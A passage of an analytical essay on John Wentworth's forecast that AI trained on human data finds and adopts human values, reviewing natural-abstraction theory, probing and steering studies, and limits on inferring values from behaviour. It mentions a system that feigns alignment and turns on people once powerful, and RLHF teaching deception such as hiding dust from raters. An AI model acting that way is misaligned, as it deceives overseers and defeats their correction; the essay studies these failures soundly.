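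Wentworth's comments place him closer to the first forecaster. He says the main limiting factor is identifying the embedding inside the learned model, so he recommends work on interpretability and theory. The failure he most expects, an AI that people have selected for looking good, is also a failure of identification, because the selection has picked out "looks right to people" instead of human values. In the discussion under the essay, he said that people getting what they measure seemed more likely to him than a failure of inner alignment, though he granted that some smart people think the opposite. One commenter was more worried about a failure of adoption, in which a system learns what people want, pursues something else, and turns on them once it's powerful enough. A single figure of 10–20% is consistent with either worry, so it doesn't show which one is responsible.

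Splitting the second step into identification and adoption suits some proposals better than others. If researchers retarget a search by hand, the two are separate tasks, and they can succeed at the first but fail at the second. In Wentworth's default scenario, the same training process finds the embedding and makes the system use it. If the finished system pursues good ratings, it may be unclear whether the data specified the wrong concept, or specified the right one but training failed to make the system use it. To avoid lowering both factors for the same failure, a forecaster should either set a rule for such cases or estimate identification and adoption together.

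### Splitting the first step further

One could also divide the 70%. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's work whose writers checked their understanding with him, separates two claims that people often conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many minds and learning systems form similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that one can describe those abstractions well mathematically, as information that a system conserves or repeats in many places.

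Multiplying the probabilities of all the claims would make the estimate too low, because the second claim doesn't have to be true for a simple embedding of human values to exist. Neural networks could contain one even if the mathematics were wrong, just as people recognised trees long before anybody had a theory of abstraction. If the second claim is true, it might help researchers find the embedding.

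The review divides universality into further conditions. One is that most systems draw on the same fairly small pool of information and ignore nearly everything else. Another is that the abstractions in that pool are roughly separate from each other. In the review's example of a rotating gear, one system might track the gear's speed and its temperature, while another might track only a weighted mixture of the two. Slightly different weights give a slightly different mixture, so without some reason for systems to prefer certain combinations, there would be endless nearly identical abstractions.

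For the 70%, the first part matters most, because a model can't have a simple embedding of something it ignores. The second matters a good deal for identification. If a model contains dozens of concepts that are each nearly human values, it easily satisfies the representation condition, but picking out the right concept with a modest set of labels will be hard. The review mentions Charlie Steiner's speculation that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful in alignment. A forecaster who agrees with him should keep the 70% about the same and reduce the 10–20%.

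A finer split is worthwhile only if success requires each part and each part belongs to the right step. Splitting an estimate into many steps also introduces errors that tend to lower the total.

### What the reviewers thought

Reviewers mostly thought Wentworth's total was too high, though they doubted different parts of it. One reviewer called 10% "much too high" but was broadly willing to believe that brains and future learning algorithms will share many concepts. This reviewer worried about which meaning of "human values" a model would represent, and also thought the later steps left out a great deal of work. People would have to choose the right concepts and point to them, notice when a concept breaks down in unfamiliar situations, and test systems in safe surroundings. If the route succeeded, the reviewer expected it to be because people had worked this out by trial and error while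 AI improved gradually, but would rather they started now.

Suppose a critic who thinks Wentworth's 10% is much too high accepts the 70% but puts the total at 1%. By the chain rule, the three later conditions together then have about a 1.4% chance, or about 24% each if they are equally likely. That is pessimistic but not extreme. Cutting the total from 10% to 1% only requires lowering each later condition from roughly even odds to roughly one in four.

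Kosoy called the essay insightful and important, "if somewhat too optimistic". She didn't think it mattered much whether this could happen by default, and was more interested in it as a route researchers could pursue deliberately. That changes the condition on the probability. Wentworth's 10% assumes that AI development continues on its current course, and the route could be more likely to succeed if people tried to make it work. Kosoy's doubts are mainly about the second step. A good predictive model may reduce the data needed to learn values, but learning them still requires some data and some assumption connecting the data to values, and she worries that hostile hypotheses could exploit the gap between the two.

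Rohin Shah agreed with more of the argument. He thought that neural networks' tendency to learn natural abstractions should make people more optimistic, and that a network trained on plenty of data about people should learn what they care about. But he was less optimistic than Wentworth about this route. In the Alignment Newsletter, which he ran, he argued that human values aren't defined well enough to guide an AI arbitrarily far into the future, and pointed to how much moral philosophers disagree about unusual situations. He thought an AI that optimised today's values would probably become less aligned as the world changed. It could instead learn the process people use to form their values, but he thought that process was much less likely to be a natural abstraction.

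Shah's objection applies mostly to the long-run factor, and it's a reason to set that factor below a half. Wentworth's case for a half relies on the first aligned AI having a basically correct model of human values. If that model is correct only for the present, the AI could design a successor that copies the model perfectly and still leave people worse off.

In a later discussion, at least one commenter thought Wentworth was too pessimistic. The discussion also included the view that AI trained on human data could become very powerful and still be reasonably safe, with other safeguards added. This is closer to the weak statement of success than to what Wentworth was estimating, so a high probability for it doesn't conflict with his 10%.

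Shah was more hopeful about training a system to be helpful, or to do what people would want on reflection. He thought "being helpful" was also a natural abstraction and would remain a good target as human values changed. Wentworth has guessed that niceness and cooperation are more likely than human values to be natural abstractions, though he isn't very confident and says they may only be natural in a world made up mainly of human minds. A forecaster who switches to one of these targets can still use the chain rule but has to estimate every factor again. The first factor may rise because the new concept is easier for a model to form, while the second may fall because the concept is easier to confuse with something like pleasing the user.

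## Whether the model contains a usable representation of values

Every calculation so far has started with the probability that a predictive model represents human values in a usable form. Wentworth's 70% estimate came partly from the theory of natural abstraction and partly from how readily networks had learned other concepts. Since then, researchers have proved part of the theory and begun looking for values directly inside language models.

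### What survives in a gas

Wentworth's standard example of a natural abstraction is a box of gas, which he works through in the 2025 update to *The Plan*. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer knows the velocities to one part in 10^20 and each collision makes the error ten times larger. After twenty collisions, which take a molecule in ordinary air a few billionths of a second, the error is as large as the velocities themselves.

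When gas molecules in a closed box collide, they exchange energy, but the total energy stays the same. So do the number of molecules and the volume of the box. After a short time, these three numbers summarise everything that still helps to predict how the gas will move. The best prediction anyone can then make comes from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a standard formula for how molecular speeds vary at a given temperature. A superintelligence would also start with some uncertainty about a real gas, so it would end up with the same three numbers.

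The argument depends very little on the observer. Chaos in the gas destroys the other information, so an alien with a completely different brain would have the same reason to keep track of energy. Wentworth generalises this in what he calls the Telephone Theorem, which holds that information must be approximately conserved to travel a long way through space or time. Similarly, in the party game telephone, the last player receives only the information that every earlier player passed on.

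### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (2025) turns the idea into a definition and a theorem. A latent is a variable that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations, as a doctor uses "flu" to explain a fever and a cough. For a gas divided into well-separated chunks with detailed states X₁, X₂, ..., Xₙ, a latent Λ is natural over those chunks if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

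Mediation means that the chunks are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

Λ must therefore account for anything that two chunks have in common. Redundancy means that an observer could work out Λ from any single chunk. Temperature meets both conditions. Each chunk has the same temperature, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about one chunk by examining another.

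The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different latents. Both satisfy mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, so that she can translate between them. *Natural Latents* shows that she gets this guarantee only if her latent is natural.

Suppose there are two chunks, X₁ and X₂, and the conditions hold exactly. Alice's latent A is redundant, so A = f(X₁) and A = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Given Bob's latent B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. Both equal A, so A is independent of itself given B. This is possible only if A has just one possible value once B is known, so B determines A.

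Alice needs redundancy to guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. Bob might use an unhelpful latent that copies X₁. This counts as a mediator, because X₁ can't vary along with X₂ once X₁ is fixed. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also have copied X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's latent too.

If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent is a function of the other's, and the two differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. If a human concept is a natural latent, an AI that makes the same predictions as a person, using latents that mediate, must therefore contain that concept in some form.

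### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation could be extremely complicated, like the rule for finding trees in a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest. Wentworth's 70% was for a simple embedding, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The 2025 update lists this as an unsolved problem, because we can infer a good deal from natural latents about what information a system has to pass around, but much less about how it will represent that information. Natural latents also don't supply the laws that connect high-level variables, such as the gas laws.

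The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same observations. A language model learns about grief from text, while people also feel it, so a person's concept of grief might draw on observations that the model never gets.

A concept might be hard for a network to learn even if it would be useful. One commenter under the update pointed out that training makes many small improvements, so it usually finds only solutions that can be built up gradually. If a solution has 1,000 parts and none of them helps until all are in place, the time needed to find it is exponential in 1,000. If the network can learn the solution in useful pieces, the largest of which has 50 parts, the time is exponential in 50. The commenter hadn't worked out the mathematics rigorously or tested the claim. Values can probably be learned in useful pieces, since even a crude idea of what people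 want makes their behaviour easier to predict.

Other commenters doubted that the theory explains much about concepts in general. One thought it lumped together particular objects, such as one rigid body, and categories, such as "tree". Another compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy. These criticisms may well be right, but they weaken the theory more than the case for the representation condition, because a network can represent something that no theory explains.

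### From the things people value to the values themselves

We can't tell from the theorem which concepts are natural latents. Trees are a fairly good candidate, since one branch reveals a lot about the species and the species explains much of what the branches have in common. Values are a harder case. Suppose the chunks are episodes in the life of a woman who cares about honesty. She returns extra change to a shopkeeper, admits a mistake at work and tells a friend an unwelcome truth.

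Redundancy requires each episode to reveal how much she values honesty. One episode is weak evidence of that, though a year of her life would be much better. Mediation requires her values to account for everything the episodes have in common, but the episodes also share her upbringing, her moods and her fear of getting caught. Her values might roughly meet both conditions. A single set of human values is less likely to meet them across billions of people, because what shows up in nearly everyone's life is probably quite general, such as an aversion to pain.

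Data can make up for some of this. Wentworth gives the example of people who have never encountered snow, who have no concept of it but would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. A model trained on human writing encounters people's values constantly, so it may come to recognise them in the same way. The theory makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, so the estimate has to depend mostly on experiments.

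### Four grades of usability

"The model represents human values" could mean several things, and experiments that support one meaning may provide little evidence for the others. It helps to distinguish four grades of usability.

| Grade | Test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A simple rule, fitted on some examples, reads the value off the model's activations in new examples | The model may make no use of this information |
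| Causal | When researchers change the representation, the model's behaviour changes in the way the value would predict | The representation may stand for something else with similar effects |
| Shared | Separately trained models represent the value in similar ways | The models may all have learned the same mistake |
| Faithful | The model's concept agrees with people's considered judgement, including where similar concepts disagree | Agreement in today's cases may not extend to new ones |

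These grades aren't strictly ordered. For instance, many models could share a representation that affects none of their behaviour. A system that will act on human values needs the faithful grade, though the looser statements of success require it only in the situations the system will actually encounter. The causal grade covers whether researchers can use the representation to change what a model does, while the adoption condition covers whether a system acts on what it represents without their intervention.

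### Reading values out of a model

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) found something like a usable representation of wellbeing in a language model from OpenAI. They used pairs of short scenarios for which people had judged which was more pleasant, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one that hurt the user's gums. They then found the single direction along which the model's numerical representations of the scenarios varied most. They used people's judgements only to decide which end of that direction meant "more pleasant", not to find the direction.

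This direction gave the right answer for 73.7% of new pairs, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large, an older language model trained on the whole labelled dataset, and 50% for guessing. The result was striking at the time, but larger models weren't always better, and the labels reflected what a typical person in the United States would find pleasant.

More recently, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (*BACH-V*, 2026) studied a larger set of ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and rest, in six open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, they collected 800 short passages, half about the value and half unrelated, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score how strongly each word related to that value. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts those scores from a model's activations.

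The researchers trained the probes only on abstract discussions of a value, then tested them on stories about concrete events and on the reasoning behind decisions. One story, which never uses the word "curiosity", describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, probes gave higher scores to texts about the value they were trained on than to texts about the other values. This makes it less likely that the probes were only detecting a few keywords.

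It doesn't show that the models' representation of "courage" matches what people mean by the word, because the scores came from GPT-4o. The probes also agreed closely with ratings from three other leading language models, but those aren't human ratings either. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) has a related result for Chinese social values. Responses that fit a value and responses that conflict with it form separate clusters in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A probe can easily separate such clusters, but they could partly reflect a difference in tone.

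This evidence makes the decodable grade fairly secure for familiar, named values in language models. That is unsurprising, because a model that can write a convincing story about courage must contain some information about courage. The remaining uncertainty was mostly about how simple the representation would be.

### Changing behaviour through the representation

To test the causal grade, researchers steer a model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activations while it runs and observing what changes. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, did this with the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include benevolence, power, security and tradition. They took 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots and had models answer each one twice, once without further instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular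 value. For each value and each kind of answer, they subtracted the average activation in answers that didn't express the value from the average in answers that did. Each result is a vector, a direction in the model's activation space.

They then added the vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale. Vectors from unprompted answers raised the score for the matching value by an average of 1.74 points, and vectors from instructed answers by 2.21. These averages cover five languages, although the vectors came from English, which suggests that the vectors capture something about meaning and not only English vocabulary.

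The unprompted and instructed vectors overlapped. When the researchers removed what the unprompted vectors shared with the instructed ones, their effect fell from 1.74 points to 0.47. The corresponding removal from the instructed vectors reduced their effect from 2.21 points to 1.62. Much of the unprompted effect therefore seems to come from a component that both share, while an instruction adds a separate effect.

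Han and colleagues also tested steering on a benchmark of text adventures in which players can gain power or do harm. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. This is better evidence than a change in questionnaire answers, because the model had to choose actions rather than just describe itself differently.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues found that steering changed how relevant a model judged a value to be to a concrete event, and which of two actions it chose, but had no significant effect on its judgements about abstract descriptions of the value. They suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors inside the models. But the difference may come from the test items rather than from how models store abstract ideas. Steering mostly moves borderline cases. In the tests with events and choices, the researchers left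 out items on which the model's answer was already close to certain, while nearly all the abstract descriptions produced answers of that kind.

### A "value axis" that measures something else

The word "value" can be misleading here, because in reinforcement learning the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from then on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for this kind of value in Qwen3-8B, and what they found has little to do with human values.

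Researchers generated 300 conversations in which a model had to rewrite paragraphs according to a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and received +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the model had discovered the rule, they compared its activations just before and just after the point where it satisfied the rule. The resulting direction tracks whether things are going well. Activations along it are higher for correct code than for corrupted code, and they drop when the model abandons a line of reasoning in a mathematics problem. Steering the model towards higher values along this direction made it less likely to go back and correct itself.

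The researchers also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer particular words. The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. The increase appeared only when the word was in the model's own response, not when it was in the user's message, so the researchers conclude that the axis reflects confidence in the current course of action rather than how desirable the word is.

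The axis is decodable and causal, and someone who searched a model for "value" could easily find it. If a system's planning were connected to it, the system would favour plans it expected to succeed, whatever their purpose. A fraudster who was confident of succeeding would presumably score well. So passing the first two tests doesn't establish what a representation is about.

### Agreement between models

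If a network's representation of values were an accident of its training, other networks would probably organise values differently. The most thorough comparison so far is *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares how four base models represent 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. The models come from two families, Qwen and Olmo, and have 7 to 32 billion parameters.

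They trained each model in two ways, one using pairs of better and worse responses and the other using examples of good responses. For each of the eight resulting combinations, they computed a vector for every value by contrasting responses that supported the value with responses that opposed it, much as Han and colleagues had.

Liu and colleagues compared patterns of similarity between values across models, because vectors from different networks, such as a Qwen model and an Olmo model, have different internal coordinates and can't be compared directly. In each model, they measured how closely the vectors for each of 2,145 pairs of values pointed in the same direction. They then ranked the pairs by similarity and compared the rankings between models. The correlation between rankings averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

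The individual correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. The smaller Olmo and Qwen models correlated at 0.90 when both were trained on pairs of responses. Two versions of the small Olmo model, trained in the two different ways, correlated at only 0.82, so the training method seems to matter at least as much as who built the model. Size mattered little over the range tested, since the smaller and larger Qwen models correlated at 0.93 when both were trained on pairs.

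Liu and colleagues call this initial evidence for a shared space of values, which seems about right. All of the models learned from large amounts of human writing, and their later training used the same sources of examples, so some of the agreement may reflect common data. This overlap weakens the result as support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about very different minds. It matters less for the representation condition, since anyone using the learned-model approach would train on human writing. The 66 values are a more serious limitation, because they are what one company wants from an AI assistant and leave out much of what people care about in their own lives.

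### What training on one value does to the others

The same researchers also tested whether these similarities have practical consequences. They trained separate copies of each model on 49 of the values, one at a time, and measured how each copy's behaviour changed on all 66. The measurements used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, with another language model judging the choices. If a model's score for a value is a before training and a′ afterwards, the effect is

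(a′ − a) / (1 − a) when the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a when it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it covers half the distance to 1, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5 because it covers half the distance to 0.

The best methods based on activations had a correlation of 0.45 with these effects, so training on one value tended to improve behaviour on another if the two had similar vectors. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of 0.05. No measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training aren't. For example, training on honesty may change fairness more than training on fairness changes honesty.

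A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so most of what happens in training remains unexplained. But the contrast with 0.05 shows that the vectors contain information about how a model will behave that the definitions of the values don't. Some of this information was available without looking inside the network, since comparing examples of behaviour also worked much better than comparing descriptions, though not as well as comparing activations.

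In a further test, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted text that went against the training and checked whether the model kept to its values. Models tended to resist this text better when their six values had similar vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with similarity between the values' written descriptions was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

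### Whether the model's concept is ours

The evidence so far is weakest for the faithful grade. A model's concept could be stable, influential and shared by every other model, yet still differ from the human one. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Most people don't think of credulity as part of empathy, but a language model may represent the two similarly.

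Some of the results connect to evidence about people. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. For each value, Han and colleagues took the component shared by the unprompted and instructed vectors, and they found that the ten components partly formed the same circle. The theory accounted for about 60–70% of the arrangement when the researchers grouped the values into Schwartz's four broad domains. The match for the ten separate values was looser but better than chance. The differences between the two kinds of vector did not form the circle.

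The models may have learned the circle from people's written descriptions of their behaviour, or partly from the many texts about Schwartz's theory. The circle might also depend on how researchers extract the vectors. *Steering Geometry* (2026) sets up a test of this with several extraction methods and a benchmark that covers all of Schwartz's values.

However, one model appears to organise values somewhat differently from people. Liu and colleagues used the model's vectors to sort 266 values into four groups, then checked whether values in the same group had similar effects in training. Their grouping scored 2.61 on a measure that corrects for chance, compared with 1.62 for categories based on theories of human values and 0.95 for categories based on written descriptions. The human categories therefore capture some of the structure, but not all of it.

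The values a model expresses may differ from the values it can represent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 106 language models with about 95,000 people's responses to the World Values Survey. The models formed a narrow cluster outside the range of the human profiles, and most were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. That would be alarming if someone planned to use a chatbot's opinions as a sample of human values. But just as an actor who always plays kindly doctors can still understand a miser, a model with a narrow set of opinions may still represent other people's values accurately.

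A convincing test of the faithful grade would use cases where similar concepts give different answers. For example, what is good for a patient can differ from what she asks for, what she would praise afterwards and what her doctor would approve of. Researchers could ask people from many cultures to think carefully about such cases and then check which concept the model's representation matches, but none of the experiments above does this.

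### Love, humour and other minds

A commenter under the 2025 update to *The Plan* accepted that natural abstractions exist but doubted that love and humour would come naturally to an AI. The commenter made an exception for concepts that depend on the kind of mind that forms them, which probably included consciousness too.

Humour shows why this worry is reasonable. Puns, pratfalls and political satire have little in common except that people laugh at them. An alien that never laughed would have good reason to group oaks with elms, but not to group a pun with a man slipping on a banana peel. The words people use to state their values, such as "dignity" and "cruelty", could also group things that have little in common except how people react to them.

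I think the best reply is that people are part of the world that the model has to predict.

A model trained on text has to predict which line of a script gets a laugh and which joke ruins a wedding speech. A concept of what people find funny would help it do this, even if nothing ever amuses the model itself, just as an observer can use the concept of energy to predict a gas without being made of gas. The experiments partly support this reply. Language models are built very differently from brains, but they still contain directions for benevolence and tradition that partly reproduce a structure psychologists found in people. People also pick up many of their values through language, which is what these models learn from.

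The reply is less convincing about simplicity. Another commenter thought that values are usually spread messily through a mind, since a person's values depend on habits, drives, principles, and even other people and institutions. An accurate model of that person might contain her values only diffusely, as a simulation of molecules contains a tree. The steering results are weak evidence against this, because steering along one direction can change many answers about benevolence. But a questionnaire score for benevolence is a very coarse summary of what somebody cares about.

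The reply also covers people only as they are now, so it does little to support the strict statement of success. Giving an AI a more humanlike mind might help it form the right concepts, but another commenter noted that someone would still have to point to those concepts.

### What should change the estimate

How much a finding should move a forecaster depends on how likely it would have been if the condition were false. Suppose a forecaster starts at 70%. She thinks that probes for named values would work in 95% of cases where a model has a usable embedding of human values, and in 85% of cases where it doesn't. These figures are invented, but the second should be high, because any fluent model has to distinguish courage from cowardice. When the probes work, her estimate becomes

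(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85) ≈ 0.72.

Now suppose the test is run on cases where nearby concepts disagree, and she gives a usable embedding an 80% chance of passing and anything else a 20% chance. A pass would raise her probability that the embedding is usable from 70% to about 90%, and a failure would lower it to about 37%. One such experiment would be more informative than a long series of successful probes.

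Agreement between models is stronger evidence than successful probes, because two networks can be fluent without organising 66 values in nearly the same way. It would be stronger still if it held between models trained on different material, such as writing from separate cultures or centuries. If the agreement disappeared between such models, the 0.84 would mostly reflect shared training data. A forecaster should also lower the estimate if different extraction methods gave different structures, or if specifying a value took thousands of separate adjustments.

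Present evidence justifies a probability somewhat above 70% that a large language model contains a decodable, causal and shared representation of values in the everyday sense. It justifies less confidence that the representation is faithful. The experiments should hardly change the estimate for the values that humanity would endorse after long reflection, because nobody has the right answers to test a model against.

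Larger models could give different results. The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and Wentworth allows that an AI with enough hardware could use concepts too large to fit in a human brain. If larger models predicted people better but their arrangement of values moved further from Schwartz's circle, that would be a reason to lower the estimate for the systems that matter most.

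## Whether limited and biased data can pick out that representation

A language model that represents what people value probably also represents what they say they value, what they praise and what they do out of habit. These concepts agree in most ordinary cases, but the identification condition requires the data or tools to pick out values rather than one of the others.

### Behaviour fits more than one set of values

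*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone can't identify what a person values, even with unlimited data. The paper describes a person using a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Her policy π lists what she would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy if p(R) = π, and the AI has to work out R from π.

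Suppose Maria takes the bus when it rains and walks when it's dry. The obvious explanation is that she prefers these options and chooses sensibly, but the opposite reward function can also explain her behavior if she always chooses what she likes least.

| Situation and choice | Reward R | Opposite reward −R |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, bus | 1 | −1 |
| Rain, walk | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, walk | 1 | −1 |
| Dry, bus | 0 | 0 |

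A rational planner with reward R picks the option with the higher reward, so Maria takes the bus in the rain and walks when it's dry. A perfectly anti-rational planner with reward −R picks the option with the lower reward, and −1 is lower than 0, so she makes the same choices. Watching her for another ten years wouldn't tell us which explanation is right, because both predict the same choice every day. But an AI that accepted −R would try to make her walk in the rain.

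The same trick works for anybody. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. The other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person prefers, and researchers can resolve many of the rest by watching a rational person in enough environments. More environments don't help when researchers also don't know how rational the person is.

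When hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program for (−p, −R) needs little more than two minus signs added to the program for (p, R), so simplicity can't distinguish Maria's real reward from its opposite.

Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the true one. Maria might want nothing and act from fixed habit, or she might want to do exactly what she does and never make a mistake. Either explanation requires little more than a description of her behaviour, which every compatible explanation has to contain anyway. A realistic explanation also has to specify how biased she is in each situation. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's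 social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They proved that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, but only argued informally that the realistic one is longer. Both claims also depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single symbol "0", though they don't consider such a language reasonable.

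This caveat matters because a trained model's concepts work a little like a programming language, and its training data is full of people's judgements about what others want and what mistakes they make. Writers often explain that someone took the bus because it was raining, but hardly ever that she wanted to get wet and chose badly. The sensible explanation might therefore be shorter when expressed in the model's concepts.

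Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires normative assumptions about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, which nobody can deduce from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. A language model can learn them as facts about how people talk, but its designers still have to make the system use them. Fixing the sign may require very little information from people. In Freire and colleagues' experiment on wellbeing, people's judgements only had to show which end of a direction meant "more pleasant", but separating values from biases will require more.

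### Telling a bias from a preference

In *Anchoring vs Taste*, Armstrong illustrates how similar a bias and a preference can look. A man watches a film scene in which a wheel lands on either £0.01 or £100. He then offers £1 for a bar of chocolate if the number was low and £3 if it was high. In another version, the scene shows whether the bar contains nuts, and he offers £1 without nuts and £3 with them. The prices follow the same pattern, but most people would say that the wheel biased him in the first version and that he likes nuts in the second. *Three anchorings* adds an intermediate case, which Armstrong considers debatable.

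Armstrong distinguishes the cases by how the person works internally. In his simplified model, one component passes information about the chocolate to another, which assesses it. The presence of nuts reaches the assessment through this route, while the number on the wheel affects it in some other way. He then describes an agent that behaves identically but has the opposite wiring, so the wheel reveals a preference and the nuts cause a bias, though he wouldn't call it human. A system given only prices can't distinguish the two agents. It needs information about how people work internally, or labels from somebody who already has that information.

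In 2020, Armstrong set out an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how much labelling this would take. In the optimistic scenario, a few examples are enough. People might tell the system that anchoring is a bias, that humans are at least weakly rational, and that humans often fail to think of actions they have never seen. From these, the system forms general categories of preference, belief and bias that match ours.

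In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control are quite unlike anchoring and each other. Some biases may even resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. The evidence that language models have separate directions for named values partly supports the optimistic scenario, but those experiments didn't test whether a model can separate a value from a bias that resembles it.

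One commenter suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people usually give the future less weight when they act than when they state their plans, and some make racially biased choices that they would condemn on reflection. If someone's underlying preferences are the same in both cases, the differences between actions and approval must come from bias. Another commenter said he thought it good to eat less but alternated between binges and fasts. A system that only recorded his meals might infer that he wanted to overeat regularly, whereas data on what he approved of would suggest that he wanted to eat less.

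This comparison misses any bias that affects both actions and approval, as with the man who sincerely praised something that made him miserable. Treating approval as closer to a person's real values is also a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one. The commenter who suggested the comparison expected it to reduce the need for labelling but not remove it.

*Future directions for ambitious value learning* mentions other assumptions that designers could build in, for example that regret is bad, or that what people say about their values should mostly agree with what they do. A commenter there guessed that people are good at inferring each other's goals because they can simulate another person using a similar brain, and noted that people do worse when the other person's brain is unusual. A language model lacks this advantage, but it has been trained on far more human testimony than any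 person could read.

### Wentworth's window

Wentworth's default scenario in *Alignment By Default* depends on ratings that point to human values without revealing how raters produce their scores. He calls this range of data quality a window.

Description lengths make the idea more exact. An idealised learner can score each hypothesis about the ratings by adding the bits needed to specify it to the bits needed to correct its predictions. After n labels, the total is

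total = L + n × e,

where L is the length of the hypothesis, given the concepts the model already has, and e is the average correction per label. The hypothesis with the smallest total wins. Neural networks don't calculate this sum, but their training often favours simpler solutions, so it's a reasonable first approximation.

All the figures below are invented for illustration.

| What the system takes the labels to measure | Length in bits | Correction per label, compared with human values |
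|---|---|---|
| Human values | 200 | Same |
| The process by which raters produce scores | 1,200 | 0.05 bits less |
| A simpler wrong concept, such as politeness | 150 | 0.1 bits more |

Politeness starts with a lead of 50 bits but loses 0.1 bits with every label, so human values overtake it after

(200 − 150) / 0.1 = 500 labels.

The rating process starts 1,000 bits behind human values but gains 0.05 bits with every label, so it takes the lead after

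(1,200 − 200) / 0.05 = 20,000 labels.

The window in which human values lead therefore runs from 500 to 20,000 labels. After 5,000 labels, they lead politeness by 450 bits and the rating process by 750. Each bit doubles the odds, so even a ten-bit lead means odds of about a thousand to one. But a developer who collected 50,000 ratings to be careful would end up with a system that predicted what raters would say. The developer would see no sign of the change at 20,000 labels, because the system's predictions of the ratings would keep improving.

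Adding random noise helps less than one might expect. If noise halved both differences in the last column of the table, the window would run from 1,000 to 40,000 labels. Both limits would be higher than without the added noise, but a developer would still have to stay within a 40-fold range. The window would be wider if the raters' errors were rare or very hard to describe.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses Yudkowsky's claim that raters make regular errors with a compact description, so the best explanation of their answers includes those errors. One objection is that neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty wrong labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong label. But the errors in that data are scattered. If raters consistently preferred confident wrong answers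 to hesitant correct ones, the wrong label would be the most common and the network would learn it.

There is some evidence of compact errors in reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), researchers had a language model suggest biases from a reward model's scores, then measured each bias's strength and had another language model propose variations. They looked for consistent, undesirable preferences that they could describe in ordinary language, and a bias that fits in a sentence takes few bits to specify. Some of these biases may come from the training procedure rather than raters, but they would be a problem either way.

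Raters can also be wrong because they don't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses RLHF when raters see only part of what happened, and proves that deception is one of two ways it can fail. Suppose a cleaning robot sweeps dust under a rug and the rater sees a clean floor. "The floor looks clean" predicts the rating better than "the floor is clean", and more ratings from people who never look under the rug will strengthen the wrong conclusion.

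### What people say they value

The 1,200 bits for the rating process may be far too many. A commenter under *Alignment By Default* pointed out that a very good predictor would have a concept of what people say about values, and probably several, one for each group. If the labels come from what people say, one of these concepts will match the labels better than human values do.

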